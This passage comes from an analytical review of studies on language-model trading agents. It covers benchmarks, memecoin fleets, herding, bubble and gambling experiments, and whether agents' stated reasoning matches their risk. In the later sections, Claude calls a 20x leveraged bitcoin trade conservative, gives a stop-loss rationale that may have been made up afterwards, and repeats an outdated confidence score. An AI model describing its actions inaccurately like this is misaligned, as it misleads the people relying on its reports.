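Cash helped more in the cryptocurrency test, where the index lost 14.3% in two weeks. DeepSeek, whose cash share peaked at 41%, lost 12.2% and was the only agent to lose less than the index. The other five lost between 14.8% and 18.6%. A portfolio with a constant 41% in cash and the rest in the index would have lost only about 8.4%, so either DeepSeek held that much cash only briefly or its coins fell further than the index. Fan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's loss partly to sticking rigidly to its target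 weights while prices kept falling.

### Too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones?

Li, Kim and colleagues, whose long backtests were described earlier, concluded that language-model strategies were too conservative when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. *StockBench* offers a partial check because it also compared agents with a passive portfolio of equal holdings. Every agent trailed that portfolio in the downturn of January to April 2025 and beat it in the upturn of May to August.

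The first result fits the claim, but the second contradicts it, because agents that are too cautious in a rising market should fall behind a fully invested portfolio rather than beat it.

Agents can trail the market in a downturn because they become cautious too late, so even the first result does not prove that they were too bold. Suppose a stock falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 95. Someone who holds it throughout loses 5%. An agent that sells half its shares at 80 loses 12.5%, because it misses half the recovery. Wang's agents made a similar mistake in the crash of 2020, when they held far more in stocks at the peak than at the bottom. To separate the two explanations, a test has to report the share of the portfolio invested in stocks each day.

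The same problem affects the main risk result in *StockBench*. All 13 models had smaller drawdowns than the passive portfolio, which *StockBench* interprets as a sign that agents can manage losses. But the agents started with $100,000 in cash and chose when to invest it, while the passive portfolio was fully invested from the first day. The models' average drawdown was 13.5%, against 15.2% for the passive portfolio. Keeping 11% of the account in cash and the rest in the passive portfolio would have produced about the same drawdown as the models' average.

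*StockBench* also varied the number of stocks available. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% on average with five stocks, and returned 3.2% with ten, 1.9% with 20 and −0.5% with 30. The shortest list had the worst return, although *StockBench* concludes that performance declines as the list grows. The choice of those five stocks probably mattered more than their number.

Longer stock lists more clearly increased the variation between repeated runs of the same model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation of returns across three runs was 0.3 percentage points with five stocks and 3.9 with 20. With more stocks to choose from, two runs can hold quite different portfolios, so the risk in one run is a less reliable guide to the risk in the next.

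### When an agent must invest everything

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, tested how much the allocation rule matters. Their agents traded Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2024. An agent that buys commits all its money under full allocation but can commit a fraction under partial allocation. The figures are averages over the three stocks.

| Agents | Allocation | Return | Maximum drawdown |
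|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | Full | about 30% | about 12% |
| GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 | Full | 29.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 | Partial | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Partial | under 4% | under 2.5% |

With partial allocation, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 had 42% of the return and 41% of the drawdown they had with full allocation. Putting 42% of the money into the full-allocation strategy and keeping the rest in cash would have had nearly the same effect. The agents took less risk when they could choose the size of their positions, but they earned about the same return per unit of drawdown.

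The researchers also recruited 19 Harvard students and faculty members to trade the same stocks in a simulation. Their returns were moderate and their drawdowns fairly small, though the averages appear only in charts. The participants gave more time and trust to company fundamentals and market indicators than to news and social-media sentiment.

Li and colleagues' experiment did not give people and models the same choices, so it can't support their conclusion that large models seek high rewards while people and small models prioritize avoiding losses. The participants could trade 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, whereas the large models with 12% drawdowns had to use full allocation. The small models, Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, seem to have run only under partial allocation, so they can't be fairly compared with those large models either. Only the partial-allocation agents can be fairly compared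 with the participants, and both groups had modest returns and drawdowns.

Market conditions also favored large positions. Buying and holding the three stocks gave a high return with a large drawdown, similar to the full-allocation agents' results. Newer models may have learned from their training data how the stocks performed in early 2024, and the participants may have remembered it.

TrustTrade is a system meant to make agents behave more like the participants. Several models gather information independently, and the system keeps mainly the claims they agree on. Adding this filter raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26% and the drawdown from about 3% to 8%. The ratio of return to drawdown stayed at about 3.3, so most of the gain could have come from larger positions. Adding a memory of past trades then reduced the drawdown but also slightly lowered the return. The researchers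 tested a separate risk-manager role in their first study, found no consistent benefit, and removed it.

A repeat of the comparison ran day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, using only information available at the time of each decision. TrustTrade again had the best balance of return and risk. This test avoids the memory problem, but it covers only three large technology companies over seven weeks and leaves out trading costs.

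### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents and 12 memecoins

The agents in these tests bought assets whose prices they could not noticeably affect. By contrast, the 3,505 similar agents in DXRG's earlier fleet, DX Terminal Pro, shared a small market. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, they traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends, with no business behind them.

Each user deposited real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a vault that only the agent could trade from. Users could adjust settings and withdraw uninvested ether, but they could not pick coins. Every swap between ether and a coin cost 2.3%. At intervals, the organizers eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and used the money in its trading pool to buy the leading coin. As compensation, holders of the eliminated coin received the leading coin from a reserve, in proportion to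 their holdings.

Most users did poorly. Barton and colleagues report that the median vault ended with 49% of its stake and that 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

### Crowding into the same coins

On 1 March, 1,544 agents, 45% of those active, bought the same coin, FEET, within an hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. The agents did not communicate, but they all ran on the same model and read the same market data, and each purchase increased the volume and momentum that the next agent saw.

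Barton and colleagues suggest that shared prompts and shared model behavior amplified the rush. In their MEMEbench experiment, they swapped the names of coins while keeping the market data the same, and models from four companies favored coins named after animals. A shared bias can lead agents to choose the same coin even when nothing in the market distinguishes it.

Crowding is dangerous in a small market because not everyone can sell at the displayed price. The simplest kind of automated trading pool keeps the number of ether multiplied by the number of coins constant. If such a pool starts with 100 ether and 1,000,000 coins, agents who spend 100 ether receive 500,000 coins. Their buying quadruples the price, so their coins appear to be worth 200 ether. If they all sell, they get back only the 100 ether they paid, less fees. The first half to sell receives 67 ether and the second half 33.

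Selling was crowded as well. In the largest wave, agents made 438 sales of one coin, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. DXRG counted 3,878 such waves, but it broadly defined a wave as ten vaults selling the same coin within ten minutes. Agents took about 300,000 actions over three weeks, or around eight per coin every ten minutes on average, so many of the waves may have been ordinary busy periods.

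DXRG also notes that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same coin. It takes this as evidence of diverse behavior, but a period with 400 purchases and one sale would also count.

The agents' portfolios became more alike over time, with the average overlap between two vaults rising from 0.304 to 0.473. Overlap is the number of coins both vaults held divided by the number at least one held. For example, two vaults that each hold four coins and share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33.

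The contest's rules explain part of that increase. If every agent picked four coins at random, the average overlap would rise from 0.31 to 0.52 as the number of available coins dropped from nine to six. The contest also compensated holders of eliminated coins with the leading coin, without any decision by their agents. The measure ignores position sizes, so it can't show how much money the agents held in the same coins. The rush into FEET is better evidence of herding than the rise in overlap.

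### How much did the fee and the eliminations cost?

A swap fee of 2.3% is very high, since buying a coin and selling it at the same price loses 4.5%. Even so, an agent would need to swap its entire account about 30 times to lose half of it to fees alone.

The fleet as a whole traded only about $20 million, on which a 2.3% fee comes to $460,000. At an assumed price of $2,000 per ether, that is 230 ether, or 4.6% of the 4,984 ether that users deposited. Users withdrew 4,589 ether, about 395 ether (8%) less than they deposited. Fees might therefore explain more than half of the fleet's total loss in ether, but not why the median vault lost 51%.

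These two losses are compatible if small vaults did much worse than large ones. Suppose nine users deposit 1 ether each and end with 0.49, while a tenth deposits 50 and gets all of it back. The median user loses about half, but the group keeps 92% of its ether. Owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents never invested, in which case the 92% overstates how well the agents traded.

Most of what the typical vault lost probably went to other vaults. Only the agents traded in this market, so the ether one vault gained came largely from vaults that bought or sold later. Small vaults that traded often may be an exception, because fees could have taken much of their money. The average vault made about 86 transactions, and if each had involved a third of the account, fees alone would have taken nearly half of it.

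The cost of the eliminations is harder to estimate, because Barton and colleagues do not publish the size of the compensation or divide the losses between fees, eliminations and price falls. A coin's holders could still lose heavily before it was eliminated, and agents that sold during the crash before an elimination gave up the compensation and paid the fee. Spreading money across the 12 coins offered limited protection, because the contest was designed to leave only one.

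## Testing for return chasing and loss chasing

An agent chases returns when it buys assets because they have just risen, and it chases losses when it raises its stakes after a loss to win the money back. Both definitions depend on a motive, which order records don't contain, so researchers look for the pattern that motive would produce and then check what else could have produced it.

### The over-selection test

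The over-selection ratio is the share of recent winners among an agent's purchases, divided by their share of the available assets. If winners make up 25% of the purchases and 10% of the assets, the ratio is 2.5. Random picking gives a ratio of 1. Researchers have to count the available winners at the time of each purchase, because on a day when 60 of 100 coins are rising, even an agent that picks at random will mostly buy rising coins.

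The next step is to track the price after the purchase. Buying recent winners is a reasonable momentum strategy if they keep rising, but if their prices stay flat or fall, the agent is taking a risk without earning a return.

Barton and colleagues applied this test to the DXAP fleet. Agents opened positions 2.46 times as often as availability would predict in assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the previous hour. On average, the price rose 136.5 bp in the four hours before entry (interval 120.6 to 151.9) and fell 6.9 bp in the four hours after (interval −15.8 to +2.2).

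The second interval includes zero, so these figures don't show that the assets fell after the agents bought them, but they make a further rise large enough to cover fees unlikely. The top of the interval, 2.2 bp, is far below the 11 bp in fees for opening and closing a position at the rate DXRG uses for its comparisons. After those fees, the average long position held for four hours would have lost about 18 bp of its notional, or 0.9% of its collateral at 5x leverage.

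The average gain of 136.5 bp may overstate how strongly the agents preferred winners. Barton and colleagues don't make clear whether the average covers all entries or only those that followed a sharp rise. If it covers only those that followed a sharp rise, the cutoff guarantees much of the gain, since each of those assets had risen by at least 75 bp in the past hour.

Other figures also suggest that chasing recent winners did not improve returns. Across Hyperliquid, recent winners did slightly worse than other assets over the following hours. The correlation between past and later returns was only −0.025, but it was negative on 36 of 47 days. Among assets that had just risen, the agents' picks did 7.8 bp worse over the next hour than random picks from the same group (interval 1.2 to 14.6). In DX Terminal Pro, the earlier memecoin fleet, each extra percentage point that a coin had gained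 in the previous four hours was associated with a return 3.8 bp lower afterwards. A coin that had risen 10% would return about 38 bp less than one that had not moved, a small difference compared with that market's swap fee of 230 bp.

The ratio of 2.46 does not prove that the model itself tends to buy rising assets. Users could give their agents a momentum strategy, which tells them to do so. In addition, about 22% of the fleet's entries were short positions, and shorting an asset after it rises is a bet that its price will fall. The published ratio does not separate long positions from short ones, or momentum agents from the rest.

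### Did the agents simply pick what they were shown?

The agents had another reason to buy winners, because the harness showed each of them a list of nine assets: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three with the highest trading volume. These nine made up 8.9% of the assets an agent could trade but 46.5% of entries, which is 5.2 times their share. Barton and colleagues found this preference for listed assets with every type of strategy and every prompt template.

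That figure alone does not show that the list caused the choices, because assets with large price moves and heavy trading might attract even a trader who could see the whole market. Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off.

The list shows only the three largest gainers. The third- and fourth-largest have usually risen by similar amounts, and the researchers found no significant difference in their market conditions. An agent that saw every asset and preferred winners would buy the fourth only slightly less often than the third, just as it would buy the third slightly less often than the second. A sudden drop in purchases between the third and fourth must therefore come from something that changes at that point, and the list is the only obvious candidate.

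Between 16 June and 24 July 2026, agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked gainers and 160 in fourth-ranked ones, a ratio of 1.81. The regression estimate, which accounts for the gradual decline from rank to rank, is 1.75 (interval 1.49 to 2.06). This comparison provides stronger causal evidence than the rest of DXRG's record, where users chose their own settings.

The estimate probably understates the effect of hiding an asset from an agent completely, because a fourth-ranked gainer could still appear on the list for its trading volume, and agents had tools for looking up other assets. The test also can't show whether an agent chose an asset because the list brought it to the agent's attention or because the list labeled it a top gainer. The second reason would still be a form of return chasing.

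The list could explain all or only part of the 2.46 over-selection ratio, depending on how many assets were rising at the time. Suppose there are 100 assets, 12 of which have just risen sharply, and four of those 12 are among the nine on the list. An agent with no preference for winners makes 46.5% of its entries at random from the list and the rest at random from the other 91 assets. Recent winners then account for about 25% of its entries and 12% of the market, a ratio of 2.1. With four winners still on the list, the ratio would be 1.5 if the market had 20 recent winners and 3.6 if it had six.

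DXRG could settle this by publishing the ratio separately for assets on and off the list. If agents also favored recent winners among the assets they had to look up themselves, the list could not be the reason. Comparing long positions in listed gainers with those in listed losers would also help, because both groups are equally visible. Filling the list at random would be an even better test.

### Trend-following in experimental markets

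Laboratory markets avoid the problem of the list because they have only one asset. Researchers also know the asset's true value, so they can tell when agents are following a trend away from it.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment that economists had run with people in 2008. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05, or 60. The agents place no trades. A formula sets the market price from their forecasts:

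price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 574 if everyone forecasts 600, so a price far above the true value can persist for as long as the agents expect it to. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they are off by more than 7.

The researchers defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced one. Among 15 language models, each tested in markets with copies of itself, o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and a small OLMo reasoning model produced a bubble every time, and Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs. The other ten never did. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very close to 60, while the remaining seven made biased forecasts.

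More reasoning did not always make bubbles less likely. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when models are capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not to work out the asset's value.

The calm models began following trends when they shared a market with less stable ones. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were each placed in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, and both started by forecasting 60 before switching to following the trend. They switched because of the incentives. If five agents forecast 600 and one forecasts 60, the price is 489, and an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing. Gemini adapted more successfully, earning 536 per period against 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but bubbles formed and burst faster in its market. In another market with six different models, only two of which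 produced bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs.

Following a trend in these conditions is a sensible response to what others are doing, so it isn't evidence of an irrational preference for winners. Still, a model's calm behavior in a market of its own copies is a poor guide to how it will behave among other traders. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash recognized the 2008 experiment when the researchers asked about it, and knowing it may have helped them find the correct value. Saxena and colleagues doubt that memory drove the results, because no model knew how high the original bubbles had gone and none reproduced the human results exactly.

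In most of the markets in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), 20 copies of one model traded for 20 rounds, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares, without borrowing or short selling. The shares were worth 14 throughout. The agents also forecast prices, and their forecasts extrapolated recent returns. An extra 10% price rise in the latest period went with a forecast return about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current round and 6.1 points higher over ten rounds. Agents that expected higher returns bought more, and this link was stronger than in studies of human investors.

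Mispricing varied widely among the 14 models. Prices were typically more than 10 units away from the true value of 14 with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, while the price was 14 in practically every round with DeepSeek V3. Prices also stayed very close to 14 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B, so even closely related models can behave differently. Ouyang and Sui report that extrapolation appeared across the whole range of models, but there are few trends to extrapolate when the price hardly moves.

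Ouyang and Sui also found a disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have gained and hold those that have lost, but this finding is less secure. They set the purchase price of each agent's initial shares at 14, the true value. An agent that has bought no more shares is therefore in profit exactly when its shares are overpriced, and overpricing is a good reason to sell. Ouyang and Sui account for the agents' price forecasts, but this does not fully separate a disposition effect from sensible selling of overpriced shares.

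Saxena and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that older models were less likely than people to produce bubbles. The newer experiments don't contradict this for every model, but they show that whether bubbles form depends on the experiment's design as well as the model. In the forecasting experiment, GPT-4o mini overpriced the asset by 26% on average and never produced a bubble, but it was among the worst models when it had to trade.

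Neither experiment directly shows how the same models would trade cryptocurrencies. The stable models could anchor their forecasts to a value calculated from dividends and interest. A memecoin pays no dividend, so a model that resists trends in the laboratory would lack the value it relied on there.

### Loss chasing at a simulated slot machine

The most detailed evidence on loss chasing comes from gambling experiments. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, listed in the table below. The researchers released the study in September 2025 and later revised it for NeurIPS 2026. They use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and do not claim that the models feel craving.

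Each game began with $100. The slot machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so a $1 bet returned 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, a loss of 10%, and the best decision was to stop at once. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a bet from $5 to $100 each round. The researchers tested each betting rule with 32 versions of the prompt, which could include an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, or the odds. Each model played 3,200 games, and each game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

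| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, own bets | Average bet, own bets | Total staked per game, fixed bets | Total staked per game, own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | $90 | $570 |
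| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | $38 | $182 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than when its bets were fixed, but the low rates with fixed bets are partly due to the bet size. A player who stakes $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average.

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by comparing each bet, as a share of the remaining balance, with the previous one. After a single loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when models chose their bets and 10% when bets were fixed. After a single win, it rose by 28% when models chose their bets and could only fall when bets were fixed.

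These figures exaggerate loss chasing. A player who bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised the share of the balance at stake from 20% to 25% without betting more. The measure also counts every decrease as zero, so a player who randomly bets either 10% or 20% of the balance each time would show an average rise of 25% after both losses and wins. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the shrinking balance and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not simply as larger bets.

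### Larger bets or more of them?

The original comparison changed both the range of possible bets and who chose them. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same maximum bet in both groups. The model had to stake the maximum every time in one group and could stake any amount up to the maximum in the other. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70, in 50 games per model and setting.

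Models that chose their own bets still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by an average of 7, 37, 22 and 45 percentage points respectively. At $70, choosing their own bets raised the bankruptcy rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini. Their average bets were only $21, $26 and $48, so larger bets can't explain the difference.

These results come from the prompt with all five additions. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they were free to choose their bets, so that freedom alone was not enough to bankrupt them.

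A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows what changed when a model could choose.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Rounds per game | Average bet | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $67.80 | 18% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 1.9 | $36.60 | 45% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $30.90 | 100% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31.10 | 100% |

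The model went bankrupt much more often when it could choose a new bet after each result. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom "opens the decision where loss chasing happens". But the model also played about eight times as many rounds as when it chose only once. Multiplying rounds by the average bet gives a total stake of roughly $70 per game under the first two rules and $470 to $490 under the last two. Because the game takes an average of 10% of every bet, the expected loss is also about seven times as large under the last two rules.

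The rules also gave the model different options after a loss. Under the first rule, a model that had lost its $70 bet had $30 left and could only stake all of it or stop. Under the third, it could continue with a small bet. The increase in the rate of betting again, from 18% to 100%, therefore reflects both the model's willingness to continue and the option of a smaller bet.

Continuing to play is enough to produce high bankruptcy rates, even if the player never reacts to a loss. A player who bet a constant $20 for up to 28 rounds would go bankrupt 62% of the time. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 28 rounds per game and $20 per bet, and it went bankrupt in 72% of games. Because bankruptcy cut some of its games short, others must have lasted much longer than 28 rounds, so constant $20 bets for as long as Llama played would bring the rate even closer to 72%.

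Claude 3.5 Haiku played almost as many rounds as Llama, with slightly smaller bets, but went bankrupt in only 20.5% of its games. It still lost $52 per game on average. It probably reduced its bets as its balance shrank, which is the opposite of loss chasing.

Lee and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of playing longer by counting how many games had ended in bankruptcy by the time the total staked reached $100, $200 and so on. Models that chose their bets had more bankruptcies at every threshold. At $100 the gaps were 4 to 14 percentage points, compared with 24 to 53 without a threshold. This comparison still does not equalize exposure, because a game that ended after a single $70 bet counts as a survival at every threshold.

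The models made a bad decision by continuing to play a losing game, and how long they continued can mostly explain the main results. An addiction-like cause is therefore possible but not needed to explain them. Identifying loss chasing separately would require showing that a model bets more dollars after a loss than after a win with the same balance.

All six models are small or date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72% when they chose their own bets. We therefore cannot infer a loss-chasing rate for the larger models of 2026 from this study.

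### The investment-choice experiment

Lee and colleagues then gave the six models a choice of gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, a model could leave with its money or invest in one of three options: a 50% chance of 1.8 times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a lottery-like 10% chance of nine times. All three lose 10% on average, so a model's choice among them shows how much variation it accepts when the expected return is the same.

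The prompt included an instruction for the model to set its own goal, an instruction to maximize its reward, both or neither. The maximum investment was $10, $30, $50 or $70, and the model either had to invest the maximum or could choose a smaller amount. Each combination ran 50 times per model.

Asking models to set a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The rate rose in all six models, though the increase was tiny for Gemma and only 3.7 percentage points for Llama. An instruction to maximize reward made almost no difference. Models with a goal also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in about 38% to 42% of decisions instead of 26% to 32%. Many replies from the two GPT models ended before a final decision, so their exact shares are unreliable. Among their complete replies, the shares were much lower but still rose with a goal.

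A goal can lead a model to take more risk without anything like addiction. A model that has $100 and wants $200 cannot reach its goal by stopping. In a losing game, a few large bets give it a better chance of reaching a distant target than many small ones, because each additional bet loses another 10% on average. Choosing the riskiest gamble can therefore be logical given the goal, even though the goal itself is foolish.

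Some models also raised their goals during play. Based only on goals that a model stated outright, this happened in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it. Raising a target after reaching it removes the reason to stop, and it looks more like a failure of self-control than choosing a risky gamble does.

The size of the maximum bet had the strongest effect. When models had to invest the maximum, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% with a $10 limit to 46.5% with a $70 limit. Letting them invest less mostly made the games longer, without the sharp rise in bankruptcy that the same choice had caused in the slot machine game.

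### Do trading agents bet more after losses?

Continuing after a loss ruined most of the slot-machine players, who could have ended the game by stopping. A trading agent can close its positions and hold cash, but the harness will call it again within minutes or hours, so the schedule partly determines whether it continues after a loss.

DXRG's records come closest to measuring loss chasing in trading accounts, though most of the accounts are paper accounts. Recent profits and position size are only weakly linked in those records, so strong loss chasing across the whole fleet is unlikely. But Barton and colleagues do not publish a figure for the effect of losses, so the agents could still have a weak tendency to chase losses, or a few could have a strong one.

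A direct test would compare the size of the same agent's next position after a loss and after a gain in similar market conditions, measured both in dollars and as a share of the account. The two measures can give different results. An agent that keeps opening $5,000 positions has an effective leverage of 0.5x when its account holds $10,000 and 0.83x after the account falls to $6,000. Its dollar stake hasn't changed, so this isn't deliberate loss chasing, but each further loss now takes a larger share of the remaining money.

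Some trades in the real-money contests look like possible loss chasing. In season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, DeepSeek took a Nasdaq position worth almost five times its account after the account had lost more than 40% of its starting value. Without the sizes of its earlier positions, nobody can tell whether it raised its stake after the losses or had bet that much from the start.

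## What the agents' stated reasoning shows about their risk

An order record shows how much risk an agent took but not why. Many harnesses also store what the agent wrote about the trade, such as a reasoning trace, a short justification, a confidence score or an exit plan. There is little evidence so far that this text reliably predicts which trades are dangerous, or that writing it reliably makes the agent more careful, but it can reveal faults in a harness that don't show up in the orders.

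### Confidence scores

Nof1 found that Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence scores in Alpha Arena and GPT-5 the lowest, and that the scores seemed unrelated to trading results. Qwen finished first in season 1 and GPT-5 last, but six accounts in one season are too few to establish a link. Models may also use the scale differently, so that 0.6 from one means the same as 0.8 from another. A better test would check, across many trades by the same model, whether those with higher scores did better.

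Claude gave its bitcoin order at 20x leverage a confidence score of 0.72, with a target $2,974 above the purchase price and a stop-loss $1,665 below it. If the price moved at random with no trend, the chance of reaching the target first would be 1,665 / (1,665 + 2,974), or 36%. If 0.72 was meant as that probability, it was twice the chance under random movement and implied an expected profit of about 10% of the account from a single trade. The trade succeeded, but one success would also be unsurprising at 36%. The score may have expressed only general conviction, which would make it a poor basis for choosing a position size.

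The score also stayed the same as the trade developed, so a score attached to an open position can be out of date. Shortly before the position closed, bitcoin was $142.50 below the target, and by the same calculation the chance of reaching the target before the stop was 97%, but Claude still returned 0.72. Claude probably copied the original score, which the account report showed at every call.

Nof1 had tied position size to confidence, so Claude's confidence scores should at least have predicted the size of its positions. But its bitcoin position was more than five times as large as its XRP position, which had a score of 0.62. Claude had different amounts of cash available when it opened the two positions, which may explain part of the gap.

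The published trade order also lists the leverage and quantity before the justification and confidence score. Language models write from start to finish, so if Nof1 kept the original sequence of fields, Claude chose the position size before it wrote the score. The longer reasoning trace came before the order but contains no confidence score.

### A 20x trade in cautious language

In that reasoning trace, Claude proposed the 20x trade and then wrote, "Precise position sizing and strict adherence to predefined risk thresholds remain paramount." The next morning, with effective leverage of 7.4x, it called its decision to hold "a conservative trading approach".

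Claude could have written the same sentences about a trade a tenth of the size. The useful information is in the numbers: 40% of available cash, 20x leverage and $997 at risk. Claude never calculated the account's total exposure across the new and existing positions, or considered what would happen if both coins fell together.

Claude's stated reason for the stop-loss is also open to doubt. Claude wrote that the stop protected against a false breakout, which suggests that it had found a meaningful level on the price chart. But the stop was almost exactly 1.5% below the current price. At 20x leverage, a 1.5% fall loses 30% of the collateral, or $997 of the proposed $3,323. Claude may have picked a round percentage and explained it afterwards.

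### Did agents keep their exit plans?

An exit plan is easier to test than a confidence score because it commits the agent to a later action. Claude kept its bitcoin plan through 443 reviews. In the last one, it went through its three positions and checked that none of the conditions for abandoning a trade had occurred.

Keeping to the plan was fairly easy because the account report repeated it each time and software handled the profit target, so Claude only had to leave the position alone. Claude's consistency didn't make the plan safe, since a small fall in cryptocurrency prices could have cost it a large part of the account.

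In the trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed positions early more often than the other models. The effect on risk depends on whether it mostly closed losing or winning positions, which Nof1 did not report.

Other models had trouble interpreting their own plans. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim", meaning a price rise back above a moving average, and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply the phrase. A small Qwen model that was not in the contest bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a profit of 0.5%, but wrote the target as 4,477.47, a gain of 0.3%. When it later identified the mismatch, it hesitated and held the position instead of taking the profit.

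An agent's plan works more reliably when software carries it out. About 83% of entries in DXRG's perpetual-futures fleet, DXAP, stated both a stop and a target. Barton and colleagues examined 131 exits with stop and target orders attached and found none in which the agent abandoned its plan. But a stop stated only in the text doesn't protect a position, and during one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

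### Agents that stated their distance to liquidation

DXRG also tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and write this down before trading. Agents stated the distance in 45.0% of entries. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. If these rates apply to all 6,400 positions in DXRG's analysis, agents had stated the distance in about four fifths of the positions that were liquidated.

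Barton and colleagues conclude that stating the distance is a sign of aggressive intent. They also report that agents chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it, so any extra aggression must have appeared elsewhere, perhaps in which assets they chose or when they traded.

The comparison cannot show that stating the distance increased the risk, because the two groups contain different trades by different agents. Suppose the momentum agents that traded most often, which had most of the fleet's liquidations, always stated their distance. Without them, the liquidation rate for positions with a stated distance would be about 1.8%, close to the 1.2% for positions without one. Barton and colleagues do not publish how often these agents stated the distance, so they could account for most of the gap or little of it.

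The result shows that stating the danger was not enough to prevent it. To measure the requirement's effect, DXRG would have to run identical agents with and without it at the same times.

The statement is also a less useful warning sign than the agent's settings. Checking every entry with a stated distance would cover 45% of positions and find about 80% of liquidations, while checking only the fast momentum agents would cover 11% of positions and find 62% of liquidations.

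In another test, Barton and colleagues had a small language model read the information available for each decision, followed by the order, and used its internal activations to predict liquidations. Adding activations from before the model read the order did not improve predictions based on 25 ordinary features calculated from the data, but adding activations from after it read the order helped slightly. When the researchers flagged the riskiest 10% of positions, they caught 71 of the 205 liquidations using the activations and 57 using the ordinary features. This model had not made the trades, so the test can't show whether the trading agents recognized the danger.

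### True and false risk reports

TradeArena, the test platform in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, lets researchers compare what agents intended with what its risk software allowed. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether in simulated accounts. The software reduced or blocked positions that exceeded its limits.

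Each model ran under three conditions, receiving true reports of these interventions and other trading problems, placebo reports with the same headings but invented values, or no reports. Intended exposure is the sum of the position sizes a model requested before the software changed them, expressed as a multiple of the account.

| Model | Late intended exposure: true / placebo / none | Maximum drawdown: true / placebo / none |
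|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 31.7% / 38.3% / 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 / 0.89 / 1.01 | 34.4% / 29.0% / 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.07 / 1.02 / 1.02 | 22.8% / 35.6% / 38.2% |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.10 | 38.3% / 38.1% / 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 / 1.09 / 1.17 | 25.5% / 35.1% / 34.8% |

Average intended exposure near the end of the test was 1.05 without reports, 0.99 with placebo reports and 0.92 with true reports. The placebo reports gave the models no accurate information but still produced about two fifths of the reduction seen with true reports. Average drawdown was about 36% without reports, 35% with placebo reports and 31% with true reports.

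The study describes the placebo as making models "sound risk-aware" while weakening the connection between their reasoning and their actions, but it did not score how risk-aware the text sounded. It did measure intended exposure, which was slightly lower with the placebo than with no reports for Gemini, GLM-5 and Claude, but not for GPT-5.5 or Kimi.

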